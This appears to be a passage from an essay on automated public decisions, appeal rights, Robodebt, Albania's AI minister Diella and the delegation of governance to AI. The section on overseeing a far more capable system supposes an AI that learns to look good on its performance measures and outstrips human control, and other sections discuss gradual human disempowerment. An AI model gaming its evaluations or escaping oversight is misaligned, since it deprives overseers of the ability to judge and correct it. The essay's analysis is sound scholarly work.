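| Colorado's 2026 statute | Yes, if the technology materially influenced the decision | A plain-language description | Human review, if commercially reasonable |

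Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, an organisation that makes an automated decision on the basis of a contract or a person's explicit consent must at least let that person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the automation instead, as it might for a benefits office, the statute must provide its own suitable safeguards, so claimants' rights can vary from country to country.

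Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble mentions an explanation, but Article 22(3) does not. The CJEU, the EU's Court of Justice, quoted the recital in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had an enforceable right to an explanation, until a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract largely settled the question. An Austrian operator refused a customer because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

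In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a woman subjected to an automated credit assessment was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

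This is close to the testing Stewart wants, except that the company chooses which changes to describe. It might tell a claimant that a higher income would have helped her without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an official makes based on a high-risk system's output. A person who considers that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights has the right to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She has to rely on other laws to overturn the decision. Because the EU has delayed the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems, this right will probably have little practical effect until those obligations start.

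Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the change took full effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions much more freely, with tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

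In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, expects organisations to explain the particular decision rather than give a general notice about the system. It also expects them to respond to a challenge within a month, or three months in complex cases. Reviewers must be able to change the result, and the person affected must be able to start the review, so an organisation's own spot checks do not count. The ICO adds that frequent reversals may mean the system itself is faulty. This comes close to requiring organisations to correct similar cases, although the guidance says only that they "may need to resolve" such problems.

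These safeguards don't cover decisions in which a person was meaningfully involved, and Samiul Huq wants the duty to inquire to fill that gap. Refusals of Universal Credit advances seem to fall into it, so a refused claimant would have to rely on ordinary appeals and public law. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement, which could close the gap or widen it.

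The draft guidance may leave another gap. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the guidance excludes systems that merely apply rules already set by a person. That exclusion makes sense for a machine that accepts only some types of payment card, but an agency could also claim it for a crude rule that cuts off people's benefits. Those people would need a way to challenge the decision as much as if a model had made it. Employers, meanwhile, may be covered without realising it. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the regulator's finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions.

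Colorado's statute, SB 26-189, avoids the British gap by covering technology that materially influences a consequential decision. It replaced an earlier AI law in May 2026, and its requirements start on 1 January 2027. An organisation must describe in plain language what the technology did within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can ask to see and correct certain personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This limit could excuse the businesses that make the most decisions, because review costs them the most. A court order has also paused enforcement without invalidating the statute. Legal 500 reports that Colorado's attorney general cannot act on violations until 14 days after a ruling on a request to block the law, in a case that the federal government has joined.

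### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a right of appeal can be ineffective. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used income data from the tax office to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax data often showed only a yearly total, so the system spread that total evenly across the year.

A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings while claiming. Averaging her income over the year would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system would treat her as having hidden income and owing money.

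The method also reversed the burden of proof. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, and staff had previously been able to get payslips from employers when the records did not match. Under Robodebt, people had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If someone could not, or never received the letter because it went to an old address, the system could use their average income to raise a debt. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator of a system should have to show that its decision was fair.

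When the Federal Court approved a settlement over the Robodebt scheme in 2021, it found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

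Some people appealed and won. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. But the tribunal's first level heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, and each ruling settled only one person's debt. The department did not challenge the rulings at the second level, which would have produced a public decision. It cancelled those debts and kept using the same method for everyone else. Critics could not easily cite the cases the department had lost, and most people who received a letter did not know that anyone had won.

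The Royal Commission found that lawyers in the responsible department had warned about the method's legality before the scheme began. It criticised officials for not acting on the tribunal's decisions. Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, but the government dropped its claim that she owed money before a judge could rule on the method. Later that year, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and the court declared it so. By then the government had announced that it would stop relying on averages alone.

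In the settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, refund what it had collected and drop the remaining debts. After the Royal Commission's findings, people affected sought more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Under the six conditions, Robodebt often failed on notice and reasons. It had an independent forum that gave successful claimants a remedy, but the department had no duty to apply the result to other people. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the resulting rule changes. Such a register would have made Carney's rulings visible in 2017. The department might still have ignored them, but journalists, legal aid lawyers and members of parliament could have asked why.

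### Whether a right to challenge makes decisions seem fairer

A right to challenge decisions can also affect how people view a decision-maker. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had rejected their loan application. They randomly varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a person oversaw the software, and whether Kim could contest the decision. Participants thought the procedure was clearly fairer when Kim could contest it. Human oversight made no detectable difference.

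The improvement was limited. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of whether Kim had a voice in the process rose from −1.84 without a right to contest to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of challenge. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. People seem to recognise that an appeal exists without believing it gives anyone much say.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Fair and Responsible AI* cites a study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which people dividing up tasks in a group thought the result fairer when they could correct or appeal it. Yurrita and colleagues note that Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several designs for appeals, none of which made people think a decision fairer. The experiment about Kim also used a fictional case, and none of its participants waited three months for a reply or lost an appeal.

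Perceived fairness is a poor test of an appeals procedure. If a survey had described Robodebt's independent tribunal to the public in 2017, people would probably have rated the scheme fairer because of it, even though the tribunal did not protect most people with unlawful debts.

### Sixty-four mistakes

At the hypothetical benefits office, an official's review left 80 people wrongly without their money. Suppose 20 of them appeal and 16 win. The other 64 mistakes stand, four because the appeal was wrongly rejected and 60 because nobody appealed.

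After the official's review, the office stopped 460 payments in all, about 17% of them wrongly. If nobody else appeals, it overturns 16 of the 460 stops, or about 3.5%, and could present this as evidence of a reliable system. It could also point out that four out of five appeals succeed, which makes the appeals procedure look good and the original decisions look terrible. Neither figure measures the system's errors, because both depend on who appeals.

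A perfect appeals officer would correct only four more cases. If 40 people appealed instead of 20 and won at the same rate, the office would correct 16 more. A shorter form, a free adviser or a telephone line might therefore achieve more than a better hearing. The office could correct even more mistakes by looking for their causes. Suppose 10 of the 16 successful appellants had come home by land or sea, and a search finds another 30 people with the same problem. Restoring their payments would cut the remaining mistakes from 64 to 34, and changing the rule would prevent a similar number next month.

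Audits can find mistakes that nobody reports. If an independent auditor thoroughly investigated a random 100 of the 460 stops, she would expect to find about 17 wrongful ones, including some that affected people who had never heard of the appeals procedure. She could also check whether the system treated some groups worse than others, which no appellant can tell from a single case. Aziz Huq's preference for testing systems over reviewing individual cases is most persuasive for problems like these.

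An audit can miss a mistake that nobody in charge has thought of, such as the gap in HMRC's travel records, until a family's appeal reveals it. Families also cannot demand an audit. If the office decides when to audit and whether to publish the results, claimants depend on its goodwill and lack what Pettit calls editorial control.

Collective challenges can come from outside the office and target the rule itself. A claimants' association could compare hundreds of letters, find a pattern and bring one case for everyone. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* argues for group rights to contest AI systems, so that affected communities would have rights and not just invitations to consult. The Robodebt class action recovered money for people who had never appealed, but only after years of wrongful demands. Lawyers also tend to choose cases with enough money at stake, and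 a settlement may leave the legal question open. Claimants also don't always agree, and some might want stricter checks because they resent people who cheat.

An office could combine these methods so that each covers what the others miss. For example, three successful appeals with the same cause could oblige it to suspend that part of the rule, have an auditor search for similar cases, and publish the findings. An association could start the same process by submitting three such cases. Three is an arbitrary number, and a low threshold would let some weak complaints interrupt a useful system. The law would have to set the threshold, because an office that set its own could raise it whenever it expected to lose another appeal.

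## Delegation by a whole people

A law that requires the benefits office to suspend a faulty rule protects claimants only while parliament can make the office obey. Parliament could give up that control, all at once or gradually. Someone who lets software manage her savings bears most of the risk herself, but a legislature that hands over a public power also binds people who objected and people not yet born.

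### What a legislature may hand over

John Locke thought that a legislature had no right to give away its main power. His argument, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), runs roughly as follows:

1. Legislators have no lawmaking power of their own, only what the people gave them.
2. The people gave them a power "to make laws, and not to make legislators".
3. Someone who holds a power on another's behalf cannot pass it on without permission.
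4. So a legislature cannot transfer lawmaking to anyone else. Only the people can decide who makes their laws.

Under Locke's argument, parliament may buy software that applies its rules but may not let a supplier's model decide who deserves support. The argument leaves open whether the people themselves could appoint a machine to make their laws. Rousseau denied that the people could give their lawmaking power to anyone.

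Applied strictly, Locke's rule would stop much of modern government, because legislatures routinely let expert agencies write detailed regulations. American courts allow this if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is lenient, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it. The Court also requires Congress to be explicit when it delegates decisions of major importance.

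*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) asks whether such doctrines could also govern delegation to software. The paper is about using AI to regulate AI, but the comparison applies more widely. Agencies and AI systems often have more information than whoever delegated to them, and both may drift from the purpose they were given. Courts deal with this in agencies partly by checking procedure. Judges who can't tell whether a safety standard is correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence, answered the public's comments and gave its real reasons rather than ones invented afterwards.

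Under this approach, an AI system could propose how dangerous a new model must be before its developer has to test it fully, but an accountable person would accept or reject that threshold. Caputo suggests that people might keep some decisions entirely for themselves, such as those about the military use of autonomous AI.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the comparison has two weak points. One is the requirement of real reasons, since a language model can supply a plausible reason for any answer. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting models will eventually reveal more about a model's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. For now, as Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, these tools identify individual features inside a model but don't explain its decisions.

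The other weak point is revocation. If Congress abolishes an agency, the people who know how to do its work still exist, and another agency can hire them. If software replaced those people ten years earlier, Congress can repeal the delegation but may find nobody able to take the work back.

### Decisions that need a person

Locke's rule concerns making laws. Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, argue that some other functions of government must also stay under human authority, even if AI could perform them well, because democratic legitimacy requires it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They place four kinds of decision in this core: those that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The argument is roughly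 this:

1. Governing power is legitimate only if someone answers for it, and can be punished, removed or overruled.
2. That person's authority must come through an unbroken chain from the people she represents.
3. Only human beings can authorise one another in this way, so a chain that ends in software ends in nobody.
4. For decisions in the core, a person must therefore hold the authority in the act of deciding. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

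When software applies a principle to a case nobody foresaw, the people who wrote the principle have not decided that case. This weakens the argument that the software's decisions are already the people's own because people wrote the framework within which it works. Engin and colleagues answer that argument by saying that core decisions are the ones that prior rules cannot settle.

This answer is convincing for decisions about whether a child would be safer away from her parents, but less so for a law that ends a payment after 13 weeks abroad. Stopping the payment is coercive, but parliament can settle the rule in advance, and a program that counts the weeks only carries it out. Authorship of the framework seems to be enough here, as long as the claimant can dispute the facts. Whether a decision needs a person therefore depends more on how much the rule leaves open than on how severe the result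 is. Severity is still a reason for caution, because officials can think a rule is complete when it isn't, as HMRC did with its 12-week rule.

Engin and colleagues describe an older arrangement in which a minister answered to parliament for every decision made under her authority, including thousands she never saw. She could presumably answer for software in the same way, but the chain of responsibility is weaker with software than with clerks. Clerks were responsible people who could explain a decision or refuse to make it. When software errs, there may be nobody between the minister and the claimant who took any part in the decision.

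A second AI system added to check the first may catch mistakes, but nobody can hold it responsible either. Engin and colleagues accept that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but argue that these advantages improve the decisions without settling who is responsible for them.

They also describe a paradox in which human authority fades as a system improves, because people find a better system harder to second-guess and more tempting to defer to. A rule that only required a person to be present would probably produce many people who confirm the software's decisions. One way to keep the human role real is to have people decide fewer cases. At the invented benefits office, software could approve the 9,500 sound claims by itself, while officials decided the other 500 from the evidence.

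Some harms appear only when many decisions are taken together. Removing one post from a social network rarely matters much, but millions of removals can narrow what a whole public hears. A person deciding each case would not see the overall pattern, so Engin and colleagues want an institution that watches it and has the power to correct it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella. Diella had begun as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award every public tender and make the process completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would oversee it. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional.

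Rama's reasons resemble the case for software without a will. He told the New York Times that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins" (quoted in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, March 2026). This is a serious argument in a country with a long record of procurement scandals.

However, a tender involves many decisions besides choosing the winner. Suppose a town needs a bridge, and an official requires bidders to have built three bridges in the same district. If only his cousin's firm qualifies, software that scores every bid correctly will still award the contract to the cousin. Incorruptible scoring software would remove one opportunity for corruption and leave the others, unless someone also controlled who writes the requirements.

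Diella's formal position is also less independent than its title suggests. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he has final legal authority over it. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the government will not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella. The people who decide therefore include the prime minister, procurement officials and whoever builds and adjusts the system. Voters can remove Rama, but calling the software a minister makes it harder for them to see whom to blame for a bad contract. *Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) raises the same problem about the country's wider use of AI.

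Sula (2026) alleges in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* that the Diella project was a cover for embezzling public money. This is a press allegation, not a court's finding, but any investigation would have to examine people, because the software cannot be charged with a crime.

A lawsuit over Diella's face concerns limits much like those that administrative law puts on delegation. The actress Anila Bisha let the state use her image and voice for the e-Albania assistant. According to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, the contract expired at the end of 2025, and she says the government went beyond the agreed term and purpose. The government calls her claim unreasonable. Ta Nea reports that she is seeking €1 million, and that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the main case continue. Rama was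 still promoting the project in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

### How reasonable steps add up

Albania announced its delegation on television, but most governments will probably delegate through many small purchases. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes people losing control of an economy through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each saving time or money.

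This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the benefits office automates ten tasks, one a year, and each saves £1 million annually. Before each purchase, an economist estimates that undoing it would cost £2 million, because experienced staff in the other teams could train replacements. Each purchase therefore looks easy to reverse. But by the tenth year the experienced staff have gone, and rebuilding all ten teams would cost £60 million rather than the £20 million the estimates add up to. Nobody decided to accept the extra £40 million, because no estimate included it.

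*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions lose some capacity for judgement each time they bypass people. Eventually, citizens still have their votes and officials still have their titles, but neither group has the expertise or standing to dispute what the automated systems do. Individual workers can lose skills in the same way, but an institution can also lose the people who would teach those skills to newcomers.

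Rost identifies three ways a system's powers might grow. Legislators may see it perform well and vote to extend it to another field. It may exceed its mandate in an emergency, and everyone approves afterwards because it helped. Or its field may have no clear boundary, as when a system for checking benefit fraud begins to need data on tax, housing and health. Each extension in the first case has full democratic authorisation, so a test applied to one delegation at a time will pass them all.

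Delegation does not always end this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change goals, rules and authority. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, parliament still controls the office with the £60 million bill, though the bill may deter it from ever using that control. A legislature could guard against this by making the office estimate the cost of undoing all its automation together, and by keeping enough trained staff to run the essential services for a few months.

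### A state that needs its people less

Even a legislature that watches costs and skills could miss a change in its own incentives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Their case has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
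2. People keep them that way deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads, because a company can turn money into political influence and political influence into more money.
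6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues examine how states depend on their people for taxes, security and law. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them productive. A government that needs soldiers and police cannot treat the families they come from too badly, and some of them may refuse an order. Officials and judges also apply the law with some discretion. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing and paperwork, a government could neglect its people with much less harm to itself, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone.

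They support the argument with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. This evidence is suggestive but mixed. Norway has had great oil wealth for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners are also a difficulty for the theory, since they do little paid work yet many democracies look after them well, largely because they vote. Deliberate control can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need. But Norway still depends on its workers, and pensioners live among relatives whom the state needs, so neither case shows what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

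The state could tax AI profits and share them out, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem, since people who live on payments from the state depend more on its goodwill. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical model of exchange between people and AI, supports their argument. Its central result is that the gains from trading with humans fall to zero as AI stops depending on them. According to the paper, economic growth makes people cheap to satisfy, but they still need someone who cares to satisfy them, and laws can protect them only if whoever enforces the laws cares too.

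Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the story as a forecast because it treats technology as a force that people merely undergo. He objects that its feedback loops all make things worse and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects strikes, political movements and conflict, which could slow or reverse the process or send different countries in different directions. Robodebt gives some support to both sides, because claimants defeated the scheme, but only after years of wrongful demands.

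*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the paper, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI that shared their aims might handle difficult problems better and so increase their effective control. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and considers it about ten times more likely that a few people will use AI to seize extreme power than that gradual disempowerment will occur. This is a strong objection to treating every delegation as a loss. It is weaker on self-government, because people who got good results from an AI that nobody could dismiss would be like Mill's contented subjects. A small group that controlled the machines would also need the public less, so the two dangers may share a cause.

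Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting what AI may decide and own, and strengthening democratic procedures. They expect the limits to work only temporarily, since countries and companies that ignore them may overtake the rest. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Overseeing something far more capable

The remedies so far assume that citizens or their experts can tell when a system is doing badly. Rost asks what would happen if a system far surpassed everyone who might check it. He assumes favourable conditions, in which a constitution confines a superintelligent system to one task, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. Humans can suspend or dissolve the system, the arrangement lapses unless they renew it, and the system at least tries to do its job.

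Rost tests whether the arrangement is legitimate, accountable, correctable, free of domination, confined to what lower levels cannot do, and able to fail without bringing down everything else. It fails four of these six tests for reasons that better engineering would not remove. Rost thinks new institutions might deal with two of these problems, the tendency of the system's powers to spread and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two are harder to solve. If no human could follow the system's reasons, citizens could not assess them even with full access. And people could hardly control an agent that outperformed them at everything, whatever the constitution said about overriding it.

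Ordinary institutions survive partly because their safeguards don't all fail at once. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question its governor and appoint a new one. Rost argues that when a system is far more capable than its overseers, the safeguards fail together, because they all rely on overseers who can judge the system's work. The system might still meet Raz's test of authority if people judged it by its record. But a system that understands the measures of its performance better than its judges do could learn to look good on them.

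One could object that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail Rost's tests because he takes them from democratic theory. He replies that the same tests give varied results for courts, central banks and the European Commission. This reply only partly succeeds, because Pettit's standard seems to rule out any agent so powerful that nobody could control it, however it behaved. The verdict will therefore convince readers who accept Pettit's reasons for that standard, but not those who care only about results.

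His assumption that overseers need comparable minds also seems too strong for some tasks. An ordinary computer can check a proof that no human could have found, and anyone can see whether a bridge stands. Rost himself suggests confining such a system to fields where people can judge the outcomes. Under that limit, it could design a flood barrier but could not decide which town to leave unprotected.

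### AI that helps people deliberate

AI can also help more people take part in making decisions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using an AI mediator they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. People in small groups each wrote down their view on a contested question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted possible statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate a vote and chose the winning draft. Members then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

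In all, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views often moved closer together afterwards. The best statements included objections from the minority while respecting the majority's position. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

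A preference of 56% is a modest lead, but unlike human mediators, the machine can mediate for thousands of groups at once. This could help with Constant's problem of citizens who are too busy to govern. But it falls short of what Habermas wanted, because participants gave their reasons to a machine instead of arguing with one another, and the machine did not check their facts. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of success, because an articulate summary may persuade people who would have been right to keep disagreeing, much as a slanted writing assistant can. A public body that used such a mediator could ask rival organisations to supply several, publish all their drafts and leave the final vote to the participants, as Rousseau left it to the people.

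The physicist César Hidalgo suggested in 2018 that each citizen might train a software agent to vote on laws for her. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates, which could argue for people's interests as quickly as automated institutions operate. Giving every citizen an agent would avoid the distortions of party politics, but each agent would rely on its user's past views. If one company supplied most of the agents, a small change to its model could swing a national vote.

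Faithful agents might not solve the problem either. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion, a speaker who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* imagines neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with its own brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might invent cleverer threats and make a settlement harder. He is unsure which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

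An agent that advises a citizen is less risky than one that votes for her. If parliament considers 200 bills a year and each takes an hour to read about, few people will spend the 200 hours. An agent could pick out the five bills that affect her most, set out the best arguments on each side, and help her write to her representative or join others who object. She would spend five hours and still make up her own mind. Choosing the bills would give the agent some power, so she would need to be able to see the full list, change how the agent selects them, and switch to another supplier. Citizens could use the same help to find out what their governments have already delegated and what it would take to reverse this.
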